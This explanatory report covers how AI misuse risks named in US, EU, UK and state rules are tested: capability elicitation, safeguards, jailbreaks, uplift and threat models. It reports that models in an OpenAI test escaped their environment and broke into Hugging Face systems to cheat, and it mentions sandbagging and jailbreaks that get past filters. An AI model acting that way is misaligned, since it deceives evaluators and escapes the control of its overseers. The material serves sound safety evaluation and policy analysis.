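# Government fears of AI misuse and how they are tested: what models can do and what they can be made to do

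## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it can be made to do?

Governments mainly fear that AI models will help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Testing those fears takes two measurements. One is of ability, meaning whether the model could do the dangerous task, or a large part of it, if it tried. The other is of access, meaning whether a user can get the model to do it despite the developer's protections. The same model can have very different results on the two. AI companies, university researchers and government institutes run both kinds of test, mostly on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and, when connected to software tools, to carry out long tasks as "agents".

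OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates the difference. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 tasks based on real flaws in widely used programs, with two hours for each to write an exploit that runs unauthorised code on the target. OpenAI switched off GPT-5.5's usual filters for this approved research, and the model wrote 120 working exploits. With the filters on and ordinary instructions, it wrote none. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the agent had taken any action, and in the rest the agent got no further than initial exploration.

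The 120 exploits are evidence of *capability*, what a model can do when people help it do its best and it does not refuse. Evaluators call drawing out that best performance *elicitation*, which can involve prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated tries or further training. The zero is evidence about *safeguards*, the measures meant to stop users from getting harmful help out of a model. A user who wants the exploits anyway needs a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards. Wang and colleagues used only the default prompt in this part of the study, so the zero applies to a user who asks plainly and then gives up.

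Neither number measures harm, which depends on *uplift*, or how much better a person does at a task with the model than with the other tools available. A model that explains only what a textbook explains gives no uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has a developer estimate the risk of some harm with the assistant and its safeguards in place, then subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had deployed the assistant. The result differs from one actor to another. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno pictures each actor as starting partway up a ladder of skills, money and equipment, with the model supplying some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory and a lone novice can therefore have very different capabilities even when they use the same model.

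### Refusals and filters

A model learns to refuse during training. The developer first trains it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge of chemistry or programming. In the next stage, post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. When the request is for help with an attack, the preferred answer is a refusal. Post-training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that it becomes more likely to refuse that request and others like it, but the underlying knowledge mostly remains. This learned habit of refusing is a *model-level safeguard*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also describes a "helpful-only" version of the model, which exists during training and has no safeguards.

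A *system-level safeguard* operates outside the model's weights. A common kind is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags the dangerous ones. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers around Claude Fable 5 flag requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and the system then either refuses or passes the request to a less capable model. Developers can also monitor accounts for signs of abuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), also includes measures that keep dangerous users from reaching the system at all, and maintenance that keeps the other protections working over time.

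A model's trained-in refusals still operate when its system-level filters are off, which makes its capability harder to measure. In the ExploitGym runs with OpenAI's filters off, an older model, GPT-5.4, still declined 36 tasks on safety grounds, and these were counted as unsolved. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI by October 2026), likewise used versions of American models with system-level safeguards off but trained-in refusals still active. Anthropic goes further by giving some outside testers versions without the training that teaches the model to avoid harm.

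Because filters sit outside the weights, a developer can sell one model as two products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strict safeguards on biology and hacking, and Mythos to vetted organisations, with looser ones. It kept this arrangement for the next version in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A developer can also change what users can get without releasing a new model. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that one update led to about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model.

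### Able or unable, well or poorly safeguarded

Crossing ability with safeguards gives four combinations.

| | Well safeguarded | Poorly safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | The risk depends on whether the safeguards hold against people who attack them | Anyone who asks can use the ability |
| **Unable** | Little risk from this model; the safeguards have nothing to hold back | Little risk from this model, but a stronger successor with the same weak safeguards would be dangerous |

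A model's ability and its safeguards both come in degrees and can vary by task. With its filters on, GPT-5.5 is capable and well safeguarded against plain requests. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, is harder to classify. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but none of 10 longer tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. A tester who used only the openly malicious requests would have thought the model was well safeguarded. GLM-5.2 also had some skill at exploit development, reaching 21.4% of the available goals on the full set of such tasks, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 with its filters off.

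The most convincing evidence that a model can't do something is that a version without safeguards fails at it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version, which lacks safeguards, fell well short, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, had little ability to write exploits and few safeguards against writing them. It declined only 23 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks and solved 4.

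A model's refusal to do a task is no evidence that it can't do it. GPT-5.5's filtered results included zero exploits, so someone who saw only those results might have decided that the model could not hack. Safeguards are irrelevant only until a model gains a dangerous ability, which can happen from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 15 ExploitGym tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic finished by April, solved 157. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post on these results, expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. AISI has warned that defenders need to act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. Models may be getting better at influence campaigns too. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within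 the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets.

A model's ability and its safeguards do not reliably rise together, so one score cannot stand for both. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models in chemistry and biology. It measured their hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, their resistance with an automated attacker that pressed them over several turns, and the usability of their answers when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the correlations among the three measures ranged only from about 0.33 to 0.56. The models that resisted best did not give less usable answers once they complied, so strong resistance does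 not mean the answers would be harmless if an attack succeeded. With only twelve models, the correlations are rough. The automated judge also scored answers about 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so *FUSE* uses its scores to rank models, not to state how dangerous any one of them is.

### Two ways of inducing, and the question of propensity

A model can be "made to do" something through elicitation or misuse, which can look alike from outside. In elicitation, an evaluator tries to find the model's best performance, often with the developer's cooperation and with some safeguards off. The model's skill and the evaluator's ingenuity limit what the evaluator finds. Someone trying to misuse the model works with the product as released, and must get past its safeguards before the model's skill is useful to them.

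Getting past a model's refusals may not give a misuser its full capability. When CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, they often made the answers less detailed. CAISI could tell because it scored the answers for detail as well as compliance. Counting only the jailbroken answers would have overstated what a misuser gained. What a model can do and what it can be made to do are the same only when the misuser has the weights and can alter the model to remove its refusals.

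Elicitation and jailbreaking are both deliberate attempts to get a model to do something. *Propensity* is what a model tends to do without such attempts, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats it as something to assess separately. The same distinction appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes three arguments a developer can make, of which only the third is about propensity: that a model is unable to do something, that it is unable to do it given the safeguards, or that it would behave well even if it could.

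Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without having any bad tendency, for example by obediently helping a malicious user. A model can also do harm without a malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. A capability test could have shown that such a break-in was possible, but a test of safeguards against users would have had little bearing on it.

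Misuse testing mostly leaves out propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, because the misuser supplies the intention. A model that would never volunteer an exploit may still produce one for a user who asks repeatedly in different words. Misuse testers also have a narrower task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that they need to consider only the capabilities that people can draw out of a model, whereas a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found. Capability and propensity can't be completely separated, however. A trained refusal is itself a tendency, and a model that deliberately did badly in a test ("sandbagging") would make the measurement of its capability unreliable.

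### What a failed attempt proves

In tests of both capabilities and safeguards, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model writes an exploit, it is capable of doing so, and if a jailbreak works, the safeguards can fail. Many failed attempts show only that these testers did not succeed with the effort they made. Barnett and Thiergart therefore describe capability results as lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least this much and perhaps a good deal more.

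Even a success shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. GPT-5.5 produced its 120 exploits with the target software's standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched those defences on and reran the solved tasks, 21 exploits still worked. The model can therefore sometimes beat real defences, but far less often than the figure of 120 suggests.

Failures are harder to interpret because they have many causes. The ExploitGym agents sometimes refused, sometimes ran out of time and sometimes stopped early after judging a flaw unusable, and some of the flaws may have been impossible to exploit. Each agent had one timed attempt per task. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours instead of two, it kept adding successes without levelling off. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example in which the method mattered more than the time. GPT-4 Turbo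 first exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a standard test, which was far below its limit. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

A jailbreak search that finds nothing is the safeguards equivalent of the 5%. CAISI calls its findings on GLM-5.2 "a lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only prompting. Anthropic wrote that it had "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1, which is the right way to report a failed search. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the earlier Fable 5 had needed a new classifier after a jailbreak led to US export controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar case,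 in which researchers learned only after a system's release that it would give bomb-making instructions. It concludes more generally that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that further attempts of the same kind would succeed less than about 1% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to attempts that use a new jailbreak or better tools.

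When testers fail to get a model to do something dangerous, the failure gives real reassurance about misuse only if they tried every method open to attackers. The test result is the best that any of the testers' methods achieved. Adding methods can raise that result but never lower it, so it is a floor on what is possible. If the testers' methods include all of the attackers' methods, it is also a ceiling on what attackers can achieve. Barnett and Thiergart put the same requirement in practical terms when they say that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities.

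They think evaluators can probably meet that standard against amateurs, especially if they can test models without safety training or train a model specifically for the dangerous task, which ordinary users of a closed model cannot do. They are much less sure that evaluators can meet it against a state with money and specialists. They judged the tests of 2024 extremely likely to miss important routes to harm or to draw out too little of what the models could do. The evaluators' advantage also depends on keeping the weights secret. Once someone steals or publishes them, attackers can use nearly all the methods evaluators had, for as long as they like.

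## Which dangers have governments named, and what does their wording ask to be measured?

An evaluator who must match attackers first needs to know which attackers and what harm they might do. Laws and government orders settle part of this. They differ on the harm they cover, who might cause it, how much help from a model counts, and whether safeguards matter, and each of these choices changes the test. If a rule covers any model that is *able* to help with an attack, the evaluator should test a version with its safeguards off. If it covers the risk from a product on sale, the evaluator also has to find out how well the safeguards hold.

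### The US order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), created a category of "dual-use foundation models", where dual-use means useful for both peaceful and harmful ends. The category covered general-purpose models that had, or could easily be modified to have, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The models also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (another name for weights).

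The order's example for weapons was a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To test for this, an evaluator would have to measure uplift, the difference between what non-experts achieve with the model and without it. A virology quiz can't show that difference. The order gave no figure for "substantially", so the evaluator would also have to decide how large a difference counts.

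For hacking, a model counted if it enabled "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. The order named no actor and made no comparison here. Tests can match this wording more closely because an exploit either works or fails, but evaluators must again decide what counts as "powerful". The order's remaining example was a model that escapes human control through deception.

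The definition's last sentence said that models met it "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous uses, so a model counted even if it refused every dangerous request. For GPT-5.5, the relevant ExploitGym result would have been the 120 exploits without filters, not the zero with them. The words about easy modification similarly meant that a developer could not escape the definition by pointing out that its model became dangerous only after a little extra training.

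Once a model was in the category, its developers had to give the government the results of *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards or find other flaws in it, and describe what they had done to improve those results. Until official testing guidance existed, the reports had to cover any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to develop, and any tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. The order set no standard that the safeguards had to reach.

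The change from "non-experts" to "non-state actors" affects who should take part in a test. A terrorist group that has recruited trained biologists is a non-state actor, but it includes experts. A study of students with no laboratory experience would provide little evidence about how much a model helps such a group.

Order 14110 also used a much cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if its training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company can count operations before it has a finished model to test, but the count isn't evidence of what the model can do or how well its safeguards work. The limit for biological models was a thousand times lower, which implies that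 the drafters thought such models could be dangerous with much less training computation.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the EU market. Companies can meet those duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers dangerous capabilities in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the general American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code expected the duties to fall on about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on what models can do.

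According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. On weapons and cyberattacks, the Code covers models that make attacks much easier for malicious people to mount or much more damaging. It therefore covers help to skilled attackers, such as a state laboratory that may not need a model to get started but could do more harm with one. The weapons example in Order 14110 left out this case.

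The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that companies must consider a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances when they identify risks. Affordances are what a model's circumstances make possible, such as which tools it can use and how many people can access it. The chapter's introduction mentions the software around the model and the computing power available while it runs. The same model may therefore need separate assessments for when it can only answer questions and when it has a code editor and internet access.

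According to the summary of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and try to avoid both underestimating a model and being deceived by it. Their methods must match the capabilities of potential misusers as well as the expected use of the model. This is close to the standard that Barnett and Thiergart set for evaluators, but the summary does not specify which misusers. The choice greatly affects the effort required, since matching an intelligence service might take a team of specialists months of work, compared with an afternoon of prompting to match a casual misuser.

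The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what companies must give outside evaluators, including the versions of a model with the fewest safety mitigations. A company can do without outside evaluators if it cannot find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is already proven to be comparably safe.

Under the Code, a dangerous capability doesn't by itself stop a company from releasing a model. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safety or security measures and starts the assessment again. The company therefore has to know both what the model can do and how far its safeguards reduce the risk. According to the chapter, it is also important to keep checking whether these measures work. The weakness is that each company writes and justifies its own criteria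 for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same test results.

### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

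The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law.

No safe test can produce these figures. An evaluator can measure how well a model troubleshoots a laboratory procedure, but getting from that score to 50 casualties requires estimating who would try, whether they could get materials, and how often they would fail for reasons unrelated to the model. "Expert-level assistance" is easier to test, because specialists can compare the model's help with their own. SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, so evaluators need to measure uplift, which is how much the model helps beyond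 what those sources already provide.

California's wording on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It arguably excludes a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit, checks the code and launches the attack personally, however much the model helped. ExploitGym results would therefore be only partial evidence about the attacks the wording covers. A test closer to the law's wording would give an agent a target network and no human guidance.

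California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use to reduce that risk, and how they judge whether those safeguards are adequate. The state does not run the tests or set a minimum score. The law firm Mintz (2026) calls the Californian and New York systems "disclosure-only", in contrast to a newer law in Illinois, the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

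### The UK's institute

AISI has a broad remit. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, it assigned it to study the misuse of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The experts behind the EU chapter note that AISI has no regulation to enforce. It therefore does not have to decide whether a model passes, and can study whichever attackers and amounts of help from a model seem most worrying.

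The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities". The institute evaluates safeguards separately. Its remit leaves it free to adapt its tests, but gives companies no figure for what result the British government would find unacceptable.

### The US order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is published in full in the Federal Register. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US electronic intelligence service) and CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets evaluators compare models. The agencies also had to set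 the *threshold*, the level of capability at which the government would treat a model as a "covered frontier model".

The order does not define that term further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. This part of the order covers only hacking and does not specify an attacker, so it is unclear whether the benchmark should reflect what a novice could do with a model or what a military hacking unit could do. The word "advanced" is the only public guide to how much capability counts. The wording concerns only capability and does not mention safeguards. A separate part of the order tells the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which addresses misuse after it happens.

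Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies as covered. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public release, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release.

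The order also states that it creates no mandatory licence for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because ten days after the order the government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that the framework will miss risks, because developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

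Order 14409 does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The 2023 order included them in its definition and reporting duties, and set a separate computing limit for biological models. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does give CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for CBRN as well as cyber risks. But a model that greatly helped a novice make a pathogen and was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold in Order 14409, which is based only on cyber capability.

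### What is public about the tests

The government met its deadline but didn't publish the framework. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that on 3 August the official said the tests were final but gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. The next day companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the framework. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to show the framework to anyone else.

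Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. "National security" could include biology, but nothing public confirms that it does. Models that anyone can download appear to be outside the framework. The NSA has a leading role in the testing, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

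Nolan reported that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early versions. A launch-ready model normally has safeguards in place, so a low score would be weak evidence about what the model can do unless the developer supplied a version without them. The public record does not show whether the agencies ask for such a version.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom of information request for the framework in August. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, but it provided a list of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, a draft executive order,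 and 28 messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a covered model. The first message is dated 25 June, so the government was already approving partners about five weeks before the framework's date.

### The dispute over a secret benchmark

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tasks secret. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also protects the measurement, because a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. When the government refused the records request, it claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim in the documents it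 reviewed.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls a government benchmark of dangerous capability a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order provided. The claim has some merit, because in practice that order's reporting duties began with a count of computing operations and relied on companies' own tests, whereas a good benchmark would measure the ability that worries the government.

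Outsiders can't easily check whether this benchmark is good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The order is ambiguous about the second role, because it gives the director "such a determination" right after a phrase about setting the threshold and doesn't separately state who applies the threshold to each model. Hickok also reads it as giving the director the final decision on individual models. The director must consult other officials, including the head of CISA, but they all work for the same administration.

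The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Staff at these centres already do classified work and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The arrangement would let experts check the benchmark without publishing it, though it would take time and money. The assessors would not be fully independent, because they have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

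Outside assessors would also do little to help people learn the rules. Hickok points out that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists cannot find out what the threshold is or whether the government applies it consistently. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the decision not to publish "baffling". Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that the work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it.

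Secrecy is much easier to justify for the test tasks than for the rest of the framework. A list of exploits could help an adversary. It is harder to see how an adversary would gain from knowing which kind of attacker the government has in mind, whether the framework covers biology, or whether the NSA tests models with their safeguards off. Order 14110 published no test questions, but it specified the kind of attacker and whether biology was covered, and it made clear that safeguards did not exempt a model.

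None of the official texts is about safeguards alone. They either look only at capability or combine the two.

| Text | Harm | Actor | Help or ability that counts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, definition (revoked) | CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control | Non-experts for weapons; no one named for hacking | A "substantially" lower barrier; "powerful" cyber operations | Capability |
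| Order 14110, reporting duties (revoked) | Biological weapons, hacking and others | Non-state actors for biological weapons | No figure | Both |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN threats, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Malicious people at any skill level | Much easier or much more damaging attacks | Both |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Anyone for weapons; the model itself for cyberattacks | Expert-level help with weapons; cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight | Both |
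| New York's RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 after amendment | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Both |
| AISI's remit | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, other crime | Not fixed | No figure | Both |
| Order 14409 | Hacking | No one named | "Advanced" cyber capability, with a classified threshold | Capability |

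## How does a stated fear become a test?

Order 14409 calls for tests of "advanced" cyber capability, but that word alone is too vague to build a test from. An evaluator first needs a *threat model*, a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. The evaluator starts with the harm and the actor, then works out the pathway to the harm, the bottleneck where that actor would get stuck, and the help that would get the actor past it. The evaluator then scores the model on a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one, and the developer or government compares the score with a threshold that should trigger some action. Each of these steps can leave out part of the original fear.

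The main US guidance on this work is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), voluntary guidance for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. NIST, the institute's parent agency, received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft. It released a second draft in January 2025, the same month Trump revoked the executive order that prompted the guidance. No final version seems to have followed.

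### From the harm to the bottleneck

The draft calls for developers to write down who might misuse a model, the tasks they would have to complete, how the model might help with each task, and the harm that could result. The choice of harm limits what a test can detect, since one designed around mass-casualty weapons may miss a model that helps with smaller attacks. Different actors also need to be considered separately. A criminal organisation and a nation state might both automate the search for software flaws, but they would use the results differently, and an evaluator who groups them together may test for help that neither needs.

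Pathways to harm tend to leave out the steps a language model can't do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that a model helps with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that many harms also require equipment, a means of distribution or complicated physical work. Controls on dangerous materials may affect the risk more than the information a model can provide.

The bottleneck matters because an attacker has to get through every stage. Suppose an attack has four independent stages, and someone without a model would get through them 90%, 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. That person would complete the attack about 4% of the time. A model that makes the first stage certain raises this to 4.5%, while one that raises the third stage from 10% to 40% raises it to about 16%. The real probabilities are usually very uncertain, but this invented example shows why a model with a perfect score on an easy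 stage may add little to an attacker's chance of success.

The evaluator also has to decide which kind of help to test. A model might explain a step, find the mistake in a failed attempt or, with the right software tools, do the step itself. A test of explanations alone won't detect a model that explains badly but works well as an agent.

### From the help to an action

Evaluators usually can't test the dangerous task itself, so they use a safe substitute called a *proxy task*. In draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises that a proxy for red-teaming should be at least as easy as the real task. If well-resourced testers fail at the easier task, an attacker with similar resources would probably fail at the real one. But success proves less, because the model may be able to help only with the easier version. For capability tests, the institute suggests starting with quick automated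 tasks that might show a model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to slower, more precise tests if the results are worrying or unclear.

Turning performance into a score loses more detail, because an average over many tasks can hide the model's result on the one task where the attacker needs help. The threshold then turns the score into a yes or no. If the threshold is vaguely worded, the people reading the results effectively decide which it is. Even a clear threshold doesn't require action if the developer has promised only to "consider" acting on it.

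### Marginal risk

The draft covers only *marginal risk*, the additional or new risk of misuse that a model introduces. For each threat, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, then compares this with what the same actor could do using other tools. The estimates can be in words or numbers. The draft gives no formula, but if *p* is the probability of the harm and *d* is the damage, the marginal risk is *p*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>*d*<sub>0</sub>, where 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. Under the draft, developers should also consider whether a model makes attacks cheaper, larger or more frequent, so a model can add risk without enabling a new kind of attack.

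The result depends heavily on which tools an attacker is assumed to have without the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes existing AI models among those tools. Suppose five models come out in turn, and each raises a novice's chance of success by one percentage point over the one before. The fifth model then adds only one point to what was already available, but the chance of success is five points higher than it was before the first model. Each developer could correctly report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew.

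OpenAI avoids this by fixing the comparison at an early date. Its biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is better for measuring how much AI has changed the danger overall. When a developer is deciding whether to withhold a particular model, it is better to compare that model with what is available now, because withholding it would achieve little if equally helpful models were already available.

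Anthropic also uses "marginal risk analysis" more narrowly, for the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk other companies' models already pose. If that argument is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

### A novice and a biological weapon

Anthropic's policy provides the first steps of a biological threat model. The harm is catastrophic damage from a chemical or biological weapon. The actors are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees, and the pathway is to create or obtain a weapon and deploy it. The presumed bottleneck is expertise, so the relevant help is whatever lets these people do work that normally requires a specialist. If the main obstacle is instead getting controlled materials or avoiding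 the police, a model could do very well on a test of expertise but change the risk very little.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe one way to turn such a pathway into a score. They divided the route to a bacterial weapon into categories, elements, tasks and questions, aiming for questions that ordinary search tools can't answer. The benchmark has 1,010 prompts. In a trial, 15 specialists in microbiology, biosecurity or the covert operations of terrorists and states rated 942 answers from one openly available model. They rated each answer's accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept it instead of looking elsewhere.

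Ackerman and colleagues designed the benchmark to correct several faults in earlier ones. Most earlier benchmarks measure whether an answer is correct, but not whether the user could have found it without the model. They also treat all attackers as equally capable and neglect the non-biological parts of the pathway. Many use questions about substitutes for the organisms historically associated with weapons. A model may have learned very different things about the two, so its score on the substitutes could be too high or too low.

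A specialist can judge that a model's answer is accurate and complete, but this benchmark doesn't show whether a novice could act on it. A controlled trial can test this by giving two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, where one group uses the model and the other uses different tools. The score is the difference between the groups' success rates. It doesn't account for the need for secrecy, the purchase of materials or anything that happens after the laboratory work.

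The score is then compared with a threshold. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, where "counterfactual" means beyond what they could have done without the model. If 20% of novices with the model finished the task and 10% of those without it did, OpenAI would have to decide whether that difference was meaningful. Once a model crosses the threshold, which OpenAI calls "High", the company must secure it before deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

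### A criminal group and a company network

Meta itself has published much of the chain for attacks on companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Meta's scenario, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network and carries out the whole attack automatically. The harm is a ransom demand or the theft of the company's most valuable intellectual property. The steps include getting into the network, gaining greater access, moving between machines, and finding and removing sensitive data. The scenario doesn't specify the attacker, but a criminal group fits well.

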